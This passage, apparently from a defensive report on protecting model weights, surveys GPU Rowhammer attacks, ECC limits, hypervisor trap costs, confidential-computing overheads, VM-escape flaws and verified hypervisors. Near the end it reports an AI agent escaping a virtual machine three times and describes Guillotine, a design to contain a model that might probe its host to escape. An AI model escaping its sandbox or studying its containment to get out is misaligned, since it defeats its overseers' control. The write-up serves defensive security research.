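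In general, the IOMMU restricts where a device can write, but it can't make software handle the data safely. To fix this, the driver should treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use. The driver flaws don't depend on the GPU model, and the researchers confirmed them in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also completed the takeover on an L4 data-centre GPU, but had to simulate the bit flips because real ones did not occur there.

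In these experiments, the operating system controlled the GPU directly. With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest kernel, so the same attack would presumably give the attacker control of the guest kernel but not the hypervisor. Ordinary writes would still fail on pages that the hypervisor had locked in both EPT and the IOMMU, but they could change the weights in GPU memory.

### Error-correcting memory

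Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair some errors. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, one extra byte appears to cover each 16 bytes of data. ECC can correct one flipped bit per 16 bytes and detect two, but it can mishandle three. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%, so these cards normally ship with it turned off.

Turning ECC on stopped the first four attacks because they rarely or never flipped two bits so close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Toronto group, reports an attack that produced so many more flips that some did fall that close together. With ECC off, the RTX A6000 yielded 114,488 flips per gigabyte, against 16 in GPUHammer, and the RTX A5000 yielded about 377,000. Across four card models, the researchers found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16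 bytes and two places where three did.

The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not offer the setting. With ECC on, they recorded 94 errors that it detected but could not correct, and one that it silently corrected to the wrong value. Each uncorrectable error that ECC detects shuts down every program on the card, and the attack caused about one an hour. They estimate that a cloud server could lose about five and a half hours of service a day this way.

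The silent error was enough to gain administrator control of the whole machine, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors could give the same control because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after one occurs. The researchers achieved this only with the IOMMU off. Finding usable flips on a card took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the takeover worked on all four GPU models with ECC on, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. With ECC off, the A5000 produced over three times as many flips per gigabyte as the A6000, while the A4000 and A4500 each produced about two-thirds as many as the A6000.

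ECC is still worth having. It corrects the vast majority of bit flips and turns most of the rest into crashes, which are disruptive but visible. To alter a particular weight unnoticed, an attacker would need three flips in the right places within the same 16 bytes.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Main result | With the IOMMU on | With ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Damaged model weights | Not relevant, as it stays in GPU memory | Stopped |
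| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Access to all GPU and main memory | Access to main memory not shown | Stopped |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | Access to GPU memory, then a root shell | Access to main memory not shown | Stopped |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Copied weights, altered GPU code, root shell | Still worked | Stopped |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Crashes and a root shell despite ECC | Still worked, using a silent error | Still worked on the A6000 |

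### Data-centre GPUs

The vulnerable cards all use GDDR6 memory and belong to the Ampere generation, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. They are workstation or consumer products, though cloud companies rent some out. The GPUs that run the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. The 70 GB model is too large for a single 48 GB A6000, and the 80 GB A100 and H100 both use HBM.

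None of the five papers reports flips on a data-centre GPU:

| Data-centre GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No flips under GPUThor |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips under GPUThor |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips under GPUHammer |
| H100 and other Hopper or Blackwell models | HBM3 or later, in most | No flips reported |

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each GPU it added to earlier work. The finding of no flips on the A100 comes from GPUHammer, the weakest of the five attacks, which produced only eight flips even on the vulnerable A6000. Large-scale testing is difficult, according to the GPUHammer project page, because GPU memory is soldered in place and researchers can't swap it as they can CPU memory.

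HBM can be vulnerable to Rowhammer. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that found bit flips in HBM2 chips. Lin, Yan and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security notice lists Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell as generations that Rowhammer may affect.

Lin, Qu and colleagues say that the A100 and later server GPUs can limit the effects of a detected error to the program that caused it, but that their ECC has the same basic weakness against three bit flips. If someone found a way to cause such flips on an A100, the error correction might not prevent a takeover. This claim is narrower than the possibility raised in press reports that GPUThor could take over an A100.

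Newer memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, has error correction inside the chip. Hopper and Blackwell products that support this feature turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The error correction should make attacks harder, but researchers have defeated a similar defence in DDR5 main memory.

### NVIDIA's advice and other defences

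NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by recommending system-level ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. NVIDIA gave Hu and colleagues the same advice. The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its notice. The researchers also informed Google, which paid them a $600 bounty.

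After GPUThor, NVIDIA published a notice in August 2026 that no longer relies on ECC alone. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where security matters most, reviewing how customers share GPUs, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. According to the notice, a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated path to the host. Lin, Qu and colleagues got through with the IOMMU on, so "limit" is more accurate than "block".

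A driver update could make attacks harder but cannot fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. Lin, Yan and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables physically apart from user data, put them in unpredictable locations and check values that come from the GPU. For future hardware, both Toronto papers recommend integrity codes that detect tampering and memory that counts how often a program opens each row.

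Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent errors are never reported as uncorrectable ones. Still, a sudden rise in corrected errors on a GPU that runs a single model is a good reason to take the server out of service and investigate.

Model owners are less exposed to these attacks than companies that rent out GPUs by the hour, because all five require the attacker to run code on the GPU, and a server dedicated to one model doesn't need to run anyone else's code. If the operator gives the model its own GPU and blocks unapproved programs, an attacker first has to take over the inference process, which can already read the weights. Rowhammer could still help the attacker reach the guest kernel or make changes that outlast the original intrusion.

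The operator can also recheck the copy in GPU memory during service. A GPU with 2 TB per second of memory bandwidth can read 70 GB in 35 milliseconds, so even with hashing, an occasional check should take little time. It would catch accidental flips and crude tampering with the weights. But the check has to run on the GPU or read through it, so an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could direct it to a clean copy.

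## What trapping costs

Protecting pages with EPT can slow a server in three ways: addresses take longer to translate, fine-grained permissions can force the hypervisor to use smaller pages, and the server has to handle each trap. The extra translation time typically slows language models on CPUs by a few percent. Rare traps have almost no effect on speed, but trapping every read of the weights would make a model thousands of times slower.

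### Translating every address twice

Without virtualization, a processor with four-level page tables reads four entries to find a page. In a virtual machine it may need 24. Bergman, Silberstein and colleagues (2023), in *Translation Pass-Through for Near-Native Paging Performance in VMs*, give a general formula. If the guest's tables have *m* levels and EPT has *n*, the worst case is

*nm* + *n* + *m*

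Four levels of guest page tables and four levels of EPT give 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 memory reads. The 16 are the EPT reads needed to find the guest's own tables. Five levels of each give 35.

Large pages shorten the walk because it can stop a level or two early:

| Guest page size | EPT page size | Reads in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 4 KB | 24 |
| 4 KB | 2 MB | 19 |
| 2 MB | 2 MB | 15 |
| 1 GB | 1 GB | 8 |

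These figures assume that EPT also uses the larger size for the memory that holds the guest's tables.

Large pages also make walks less frequent, because one cached translation for a 2 MB page covers as much memory as 512 translations for 4 KB pages. Both the guest and the hypervisor must use large pages to get the full benefit.

The slowdown depends on how often a program needs an address translation that isn't in the cache. Bergman and colleagues found that some workloads ran up to 2.4 times slower with two-stage translation. Programs that read scattered addresses across a large memory slow down the most. Inference on a CPU should slow down less because it reads the weights in long, continuous runs.

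The benefit of large pages was already clear when EPT was new. Hypervisors had previously used shadow paging, in which software maintains a single set of tables that combines both translations. VMware's *Performance Evaluation of Intel EPT Hardware Assist* (2009) compared the two methods on a Java benchmark with eight virtual processors. In a 64-bit guest, EPT was 17% slower than shadow paging with small pages and 1% faster with large pages. *HyperEnclave* (2022) describes a system that isolates programs with a hypervisor and uses large pages where possible. It reports less than 1% virtualization overhead in most benchmarks.

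The most relevant figures for model weights come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 2 models on Intel Xeon CPUs. The models ran 1.82–5.38% slower in an ordinary virtual machine than on the same server without one. Cloud customers who rent virtual machines already have this slowdown, whether or not the hypervisor restricts any pages. An operator who puts a hypervisor on a bare-metal server to protect the weights would add it.

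### Splitting large pages

To give part of a 2 MB page its own permission, the hypervisor must split the page into 512 pages of 4 KB each. A single split has very little effect on speed, but splitting most of the memory a program uses can slow the program noticeably.

Mapping the 70 GB model with 2 MB pages takes 267 KB of EPT entries, which can fit in a server core's own cache. With 4 KB pages, the entries take up 137 MB and no longer fit, so the processor would have to fetch more of them from slower memory.

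For a rough estimate, suppose each walk delays a core by 50 nanoseconds and each pass through the weights needs one walk per page. With 4 KB pages, the 17.1 million walks take 0.85 seconds of processor time, or about 13 milliseconds if 64 cores share the work equally. Reading 70 GB at 500 GB per second takes 140 milliseconds, so the walks could make each pass nearly a tenth longer. With 2 MB pages, the walks take less than 2 milliseconds of processor time across all cores, which is negligible. The real loss could be smaller in both cases because processors can overlap walks with other work.

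Page size can affect performance even when all the pages are large. On a server with two processors, Chrapek and colleagues found that using 2 MB pages instead of 1 GB pages added 3.19–5.20% overhead.

If read-only weights fill whole 2 MB pages, the hypervisor does not need to split those pages unless it has to trace accesses in finer detail. The CPU's inference code and most adapters are much smaller than the model, so splitting their pages should add little overhead.

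Using separate EPT views for different code can also cause extra walks. *Divide et Impera* (2018) describes a system that gives each Windows driver its own view. It reports that changing views flushed cached translations and slowed the memory accesses that followed. Other researchers have shown that a hypervisor can avoid this flush.

### From a bare switch to a handled trap

The shortest possible trap switches to the hypervisor and returns immediately. *The Cost of Virtualization Exits*, a December 2014 blog post, timed this on an Intel Core i7-3960X by having the guest make a request that the hypervisor ignored. With the virtual processors fixed to particular cores, about 95% of the round trips took 1,600–1,700 cycles, or roughly half a microsecond at 3.3 GHz.

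That figure may be too low for a modern server, because defences against processor flaws such as Spectre have since added work to the switch between guest and hypervisor. QEMU's *Micro-Optimizing KVM VM-Exits* (2019) describes a developer's attempts to recover some of the lost speed in KVM.

A useful trap takes longer because something has to examine the event and complete the blocked instruction. In *EPT Switching vs. Instruction Repair vs. Instruction Emulation*, Beierlieb, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) timed the whole process on 20 computers with Intel Core processors released between 2014 and 2023. They used the Xen hypervisor to monitor a Windows guest and set breakpoints, instructions that cause a trap when the guest reaches them. The monitoring program ran in a separate virtual machine and did no analysis, so the times cover only handling the trap.

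The four methods ranked the same on every machine for which they had valid measurements:

1. Emulating the original instruction was fastest. The median was as low as 15 microseconds on recent processors such as the Core i7-12700H and Core i9-13900HX.
2. Switching to an EPT view without the breakpoint, running one instruction and switching back was slower. In this version, Xen finished the job itself without consulting the monitor again.
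3. The same method took longer when Xen had to notify the monitor a second time.
4. Restoring the original instruction in memory, running it and putting the breakpoint back was slowest.

Even the fastest method took about 30 times as long as the bare switch measured in 2014. Much of the difference arises because the monitor runs in another virtual machine. Under Xen, emulation needs at least four transitions into or out of a virtual machine, and the single-stepping methods can need eight. A handler built into the hypervisor could avoid many of these, so it would probably take between half a microsecond and 15 microseconds.

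The team also tested read traps, which monitoring tools use to hide breakpoints from programs that inspect their own code. Emulating a trapped read took about as long as emulating a breakpoint. The trap covered the entire 4 KB page, so reading the page one byte at a time caused 4,096 traps. At 15 microseconds each, they would take about 61 milliseconds.

Faster processors don't seem to speed up trapping much. Beierlieb and colleagues compared a Core i7-4790K from 2014 with a Core i7-13700K from 2022, both running at fixed speeds. The newer chip scored more than twice as high on a calculation benchmark, but it handled breakpoints at about the same speed. All 20 machines they tested were desktops, laptops or small workstations, so the exact times may differ on a server.

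### Trapping reads of a 70 GB model

Suppose the 70 GB model runs on a CPU that reads weights 64 bytes at a time. One pass through the weights takes about 1.09 billion reads, and at 500 GB per second it finishes in 0.14 seconds. If every read caused a trap and each trap took one microsecond, the traps alone would take about 18 minutes. At the measured 15 microseconds per trap, they would take more than four and a half hours.

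For a single user, a 200-token answer needs 200 passes and would normally take 28 seconds at this memory speed. It would take two and a half days with one-microsecond traps and 38 days with 15-microsecond traps.

These figures assume that the server handles one trap at a time. If 64 cores could handle traps in parallel without delaying each other, a pass would take 17 seconds at one microsecond per trap, which is still more than 100 times slower than normal. A single monitoring program like the one in the 2025 tests would probably become a bottleneck with far fewer than 64 cores.

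The hypervisor could reduce the cost by trapping only the first read of each page, then allowing further reads until the pass ends. The table shows how much time the traps would add to each pass if the server handled them one at a time:

| What causes a trap | Traps per pass | At 0.5 µs | At 1 µs | At 15 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 64-byte read | 1.09 billion | 9 minutes | 18 minutes | 4.6 hours |
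| First read of each 4 KB page | 17.1 million | 8.5 seconds | 17 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| First read of each 2 MB page | 33,400 | 17 milliseconds | 33 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Forbidden writes to read-only pages | 0 in normal use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trapping once per 2 MB page, at one microsecond per trap, would add 24% to the 0.14-second pass, plus the time to block the pages again and flush the old translations. That overhead seems almost tolerable, but the hypervisor would miss all later reads of each page during the pass, and EPT's accessed flags provide much the same information without any traps.

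Read-only pages cause no traps in normal use. Their main overhead comes when the model loads, because the hypervisor has to set about 33,400 entries for 2 MB pages and flush the old translations once.

*Divide et Impera* describes the same advantage in a system that protects driver data. An earlier tool, AllMemPro, trapped both permitted and forbidden accesses. The newer MemoryRanger let permitted accesses through and was about three times faster.

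Traps are still practical for rare events, such as writes to locked code or reads of leftover weights. A thousand traps per second at 15 microseconds each would use 1.5% of one core.

### Starting a confidential server

Confidential computing has less overhead than trapping every read because the hardware enforces the protection as the program runs. Its main technologies for virtual machines are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP.

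Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential VMs Explained* that a confidential virtual machine could take more than twice as long to boot as an ordinary one. The guest also has to accept each piece of memory before using it, which made the first allocation up to 92% slower. These delays are mostly one-time for a service that runs for weeks, but they matter to an operator who often starts new machines to handle changes in demand.

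Loading the model onto a GPU is slower too, because the server has to encrypt the weights before sending them over PCIe. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports transfer speeds of 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second without it. At those speeds, the 70 GB model would take 20 seconds to transfer instead of 1.4. In another test in the paper, large encrypted transfers reached about 10 GB per second, which would reduce the 20 seconds to seven. The difference disappears if storage is slower than the PCIe link in either mode.

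Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long the virtual machine takes to start or to complete attestation, the hardware-signed check of what a machine is running, so the total setup time for a confidential AI server is still unclear.

### Confidential inference on a CPU

Confidential computing makes each trap slower because the processor has to protect the guest's state before the hypervisor takes over. Misono and colleagues found that switching to the hypervisor took up to 3.3 times as long under SEV-SNP as in an ordinary virtual machine, and up to 6.8 times as long under TDX. They tested SEV-SNP on a fourth-generation AMD EPYC and TDX on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon.

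These slower switches can slow AI software that never accesses a protected page. An idle virtual processor normally hands control to the hypervisor and has to switch back when work arrives. The BERT language model, running on the CPU, lost up to 18% of its performance in a large confidential virtual machine. Memory protection accounted for only part of the loss, since it reduced performance in memory tests by an average of 7.29% with SEV-SNP and 4.06% with TDX. Letting idle virtual processors wait inside the guest reduced the loss but wasted some processor time.

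Chrapek and colleagues measured a total performance loss of 5.51–10.68% when running Llama 2 with TDX on one Intel processor, compared with a server without virtualization. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, the loss was 3.02–7.01%. The total loss rose to 12.11–23.81% on two processors, partly because the server had to encrypt data moving between them. The team's settings for which processor's memory to use also had no effect under TDX, and TDX used 2 MB pages even when the team provided 1 GB ones.

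### Confidential inference on a GPU

Published measurements for GPUs vary much more. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Microsoft's cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith used one in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, tested B200 GPUs from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

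| Study | GPUs | Model and software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% across request sizes |
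| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 2.8–3.6% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, but they divide the difference by the lower throughput, measured under confidential computing. The table instead shows the drop as a percentage of normal throughput, which is probably how a buyer would understand it.

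Users would also notice a delay before an answer begins. In Wang and colleagues' tests at a fixed request rate, confidential mode increased the time to the first token by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in the ordinary version.

The software seems to matter more than the GPU generation, so the table doesn't show that Blackwell has mostly solved the problem. Asad and Grunseid found losses from almost nothing to 39% on the same kind of GPU. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the loss on their H100, so better software might have reduced it.

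### Where confidential GPUs lose time

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations. Asad and Grunseid traced the performance losses to communication, including the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command to start a GPU program took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 microseconds normally.

The extra 12 microseconds per command add up because generating one token can involve many such commands. With vLLM, a common inference program, a small model needed about 185 per step. The delays lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and cut throughput by a third. Recording a series of commands in advance and sending them as one, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, reduces the delay. In an artificial test that put the whole step into one graph, the slowdown fell from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

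Standard software can also leave the GPU waiting. After each step, the server copies the new token from the GPU to the CPU. The GPU normally starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy delayed that step. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% in the worst case, which explains most of the 34–39% loss. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread almost eliminated it.

Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. On the B200s, encryption reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, by 10–18%. The effect on inference depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 lost less throughput on four GPUs than on eight, and four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. The loss was greater for short answers because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt. In single runs, it was 14.4%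 for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

Training involves more of this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 10–13% in most configurations on eight B200s. A training step took 24% longer for a dense model using a number format with fewer bits.

When a model needs several H100s, confidential data has to travel between them through the CPU because the H100 doesn't encrypt its NVLink traffic. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB per second between confidential machines with one H100 each, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary machines.

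Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for a single confidential H100, then testing with real traffic. To match the output of 100 ordinary GPUs, an operator would need about 103 confidential ones at a 3% loss, 121 at 17.5%, or 164 at 39%. For a large service, fixing the software first could save far more than using an ordinary virtual machine instead of TDX.

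## When the hypervisor or host is compromised

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can make a read-only page of weights writable, change some values and make it read-only again. Copying the weights is easier, because EPT does not restrict the hypervisor's own reads. The attacker can read all of the guest's memory without causing an EPT violation, and software inside the guest has no reliable way to detect these reads.

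On a server without confidential computing, the attacker can usually access the weights on the GPU too. The attacker can also defeat other safeguards that run in the hypervisor, for example by making a hash check pass for altered weights or removing a bandwidth limit on the virtual network card.

### What the model owner has to trust

The trusted computing base of a page lock is much larger than the code that sets the permissions. KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel, as Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) explains, so it shares memory and privileges with that kernel's network code, file systems and device drivers. A flaw in any of them could expose a guest. On a typical KVM server, the owner of the weights depends on:

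- the processor, its microcode and the firmware that starts the server;
- the host's Linux kernel, including KVM;
- the program that creates each virtual machine and emulates its devices, usually QEMU;
- the provider's management software, which can start, copy and move virtual machines;
- the people who administer these systems or write their code.

QEMU normally maps all of the guest's memory into its own process. An attacker who takes over QEMU can therefore read plaintext weights in main memory without taking over the host kernel.

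*Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) points out that cloud providers control this whole stack and that customers can't see into it. The paper lists supply-chain attacks and rogue employees among the threats. An administrator who is already allowed to inspect a guest's memory can copy a model without exploiting a software flaw.

### Escapes from virtual machines

An outsider who has taken over a guest has to break out of it before they can control the hypervisor. Between June and October 2026, researchers published four flaws that allow such an escape on Linux hosts. One of them, ITScape, was the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on 64-bit Arm processors, according to Security Affairs' *Januscape*. The other three affect Intel and AMD servers:

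| Flaw | Location | What an attacker in a guest could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | KVM, from August 2010 to June 2026 | Gain root access to the host | Kernel update |
| Zapscape | KVM's support for guests that run their own virtual machines | Run commands on the host as root | Kernel update |
| PwnEscape | The host kernel's networking code | Read host memory; in the lab, also crash or take over the host | Kernel update, deliberately partial |

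Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years. Red Hat (2026) traces the flaw behind Zapscape to 2008, though it became serious only with a 2020 change to Linux. KVM is widely used and many people review it, so the number of published flaws probably reflects how hard researchers are looking more than how many flaws remain. One researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, disclosed ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape within about three months.

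AI is making it easier to find flaws in the isolation between a virtual machine and its host. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found PwnEscape using GPT-5.6 Sol as the "primary reasoning engine", according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times, even after the tester had updated the host and rebuilt QEMU from its latest source.

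Nobody had reported real-world use of Januscape when UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* appeared, or of PwnEscape when The Hacker News covered it. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who escapes and only reads memory may leave little evidence.

Zapscape is a risk where untrusted guests can use nested virtualization, which lets them run their own hypervisor, according to The Hacker News (2026). This matters particularly for page protection because a customer who wants to lock pages with their own hypervisor on a rented virtual machine needs nested virtualization. A provider that offers it gives every such customer access to more of KVM's code, including the part where Kim found the flaw.

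Official descriptions can also understate the danger. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* lists instability or denial of service as the possible results of Zapscape, but Kim demonstrated full control of the host. An operator who prioritizes patches from that summary alone might leave the vulnerability open too long.

PwnEscape is the only one of the four with a published demonstration against a live commercial service. Yibelo read host memory from the production sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company, at about 32 bytes per network packet. At 100,000 packets per second, copying 70 GB would take about six hours if every packet returned a new piece of the model. However, Vercel says nobody in its security challenge read a customer's files, secrets or application data. Yibelo took over a host only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's.

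The rewards for these discoveries are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, and Yibelo received $50,000 for PwnEscape, according to Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*. A criminal or a government would pay a different price for an escape, but a well-funded thief could clearly afford to look for one.

### Leaks through the processor

Memory can also leak from the host to a guest even when the hypervisor's code has no bugs. To save time, processors predict which instructions a program will run next and start on them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces can remain in its caches, and an attacker can sometimes recover secret data from them. The Spectre attacks, first published in 2018, work this way.

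In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that uses this effect across the guest-host boundary. Openwall (2025) reports that the branch predictor in AMD's Zen processors, up to and including Zen 5, did not distinguish guest code from host code. A malicious guest on a Zen 4 machine could read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract that Semiconductor Engineering reprinted.

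At that speed, copying the 70 GB model would take 69 years. But a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes. The researchers extracted disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. If QEMU decrypts the disk that holds the weight file, the key is a much better target than the weights, though the thief still needs a copy of the encrypted file.

The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* warns that an ordinary program in a guest may be able to use the hypervisor to attack its own guest kernel. EPT permissions don't prevent this, because the reads that leak data happen in a host process.

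The documentation also lists several Intel generations as vulnerable, including Alder Lake and newer, and Skylake parts without a later hardware defence. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing defences can deal with the problem, and Linux distributions have released patches. The fix flushes the branch predictor after a guest hands over control. The researchers found that flushing it selectively had little effect on speed in common cases.

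### Smaller hypervisors

A smaller hypervisor has fewer places for flaws. Firecracker is much smaller than QEMU and leaves out most of the virtual devices. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in tests with these agents but still had vulnerabilities.

Replacing QEMU with Firecracker removes a large program from the trusted computing base, but Firecracker still runs on KVM and the host's Linux kernel, which is larger than QEMU. PwnEscape was in the kernel's networking code, so Firecracker's small size didn't prevent it, and pwn.ai found nothing wrong with how Vercel had configured its sandbox.

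*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products on six measures, including attack surface, past vulnerabilities and speed of patching. It finds that no single measure is enough to judge them. A small hypervisor patched late could well be worse than a large one patched promptly.

An operator who only wants to lock pages could use something even smaller than Firecracker. On a server that runs one model in one virtual machine, the hypervisor only needs to fill in the EPT and IOMMU tables, handle a few traps and check hashes. It doesn't need to schedule guests or emulate a network card, so it could be very small if it ran directly on the hardware and gave the guest the real devices. But somebody has to write and maintain it for each new generation of servers, and most cloud customers can't replace the provider's hypervisor.

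### Verified hypervisors

If a hypervisor is small enough, its developers can prove mathematically that the code follows its specification. AWS did this for its Nitro Isolation Engine, which became available in June 2026 on all machines with Arm-based Graviton5 processors. InfoQ (2026) reports that these are the first machines in a major public cloud to have formally verified hypervisor isolation.

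AWS formally verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, not its whole hypervisor. As The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* explains, the existing Nitro hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but the engine checks and controls any action that involves a guest. The engine also controls the second-stage translation tables, Arm's counterpart to EPT, according to AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*. A mistake in the scheduler should therefore not be enough to give one customer access to another's memory.

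The proofs establish functional correctness, meaning that each operation does what the specification describes. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks all of their more than 330,000 lines. This is much stronger evidence than testing, because the proofs cover every input that the formal model allows.

But every such proof is about a mathematical model of the code and the processor. It applies to a real server only if the specification describes the right behaviour, the compiler and the chip behave as the model assumes, and the firmware starts only the verified code. A proof of functional correctness also doesn't rule out leaks through timing or branch prediction unless the model includes them. VMScape works even if QEMU's logic has no errors, so a proof that QEMU followed its specification would not have prevented it.

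AWS emphasises that the engine is also meant to isolate guests from AWS's own operators, which addresses rogue administrators as well as outside attackers. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers will be able to review the implementation and its proofs. However, isolating virtual machines does not lock the pages inside them, so an intruder in the guest kernel could still change that guest's weights unless the hypervisor also locked the pages that hold them.

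### Measured boot and attestation

A perfect hypervisor is no use to a model owner if the provider's server is running a different one. With measured boot, the server records what it starts, and the owner can check the record before sending any secrets:

1. Each piece of startup software hashes the next piece before running it. A protected chip, or a protected part of the processor, stores the results.
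2. The hardware signs a report that contains these measurements.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes the same check for confidential computing hardware. The report covers the loaded code and its initial state, and several parties can verify it independently. An attacker who replaces the hypervisor on disk and restarts the server will produce the wrong measurements, so they will not get the key.

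The attestation report covers the software the server loaded at startup, so its measurements stay the same if an attacker later escapes a virtual machine by exploiting a flaw in the running host kernel. Any KVM host with the Januscape flaw would have passed the check for years, because the approved kernel itself contained it.

Attestation is still useful after someone publishes a fix, because the owner can remove the old kernel from the approved list so that hosts without the update no longer receive keys. Withdrawing a key doesn't erase plaintext from memory, though, so the owner has to shut down servers that have already decrypted the weights or move the service off them.

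The owner also has to know what software an approved measurement represents. If the provider keeps its hypervisor's code secret, a matching hash proves only that the hypervisor hasn't changed since the measurement was approved. Attestation is far more informative if the owner has the source code and can reproduce the hash from it.

### Separate cores for each guest

Large clouds already give most guests their own processor cores. Zhou and colleagues report that Amazon pins cores to particular guests, and that Amazon and Microsoft both allocate memory in fixed amounts. But when a trap occurs, the hypervisor still runs on the guest's core, so the hypervisor and guest share caches, branch predictors and other internal parts. Zhou and colleagues argue that processors have become too complicated for anyone to be sure what leaks between programs on the same core.

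The core slicing design takes the hypervisor off guests' cores. Each guest receives a "slice" of the machine with its own cores, memory and devices, and runs at the highest privilege level on its cores. Simple hardware registers restrict which memory those cores can reach, and a secure reset prepares a core for its next guest. A slice manager on another core starts and stops guests, but a guest doesn't have to trust it for anything else.

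This would prevent leaks like VMScape, because guest and host code would never share a core. It would not stop leaks between cores, such as the CrossTalk attack that Zhou and colleagues cite. The design also needs new hardware. The team built a working prototype on RISC-V, an open processor design. Its x86 prototype lacks the security features and served only to measure performance, which matched that of a server without virtualization.

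Core slicing would remove the layer that page protection relies on, because no hypervisor would run beneath the guest kernel. However, Zhou and colleagues' design allows a guest to run its own hypervisor inside its slice. A model owner could use a small hypervisor there, which the provider could not modify, to lock the weights against the guest kernel. That seems better than nested virtualization, where the provider's hypervisor can override anything the customer's hypervisor does.

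### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies core separation to a host where the AI model itself may be the attacker. Mickens and his colleagues worry about a model that studies the system around it to find a way out, by accident or malice, and about one that rewrites itself to become more capable. They propose a hypervisor, Guillotine, that such a model could neither examine nor reach.

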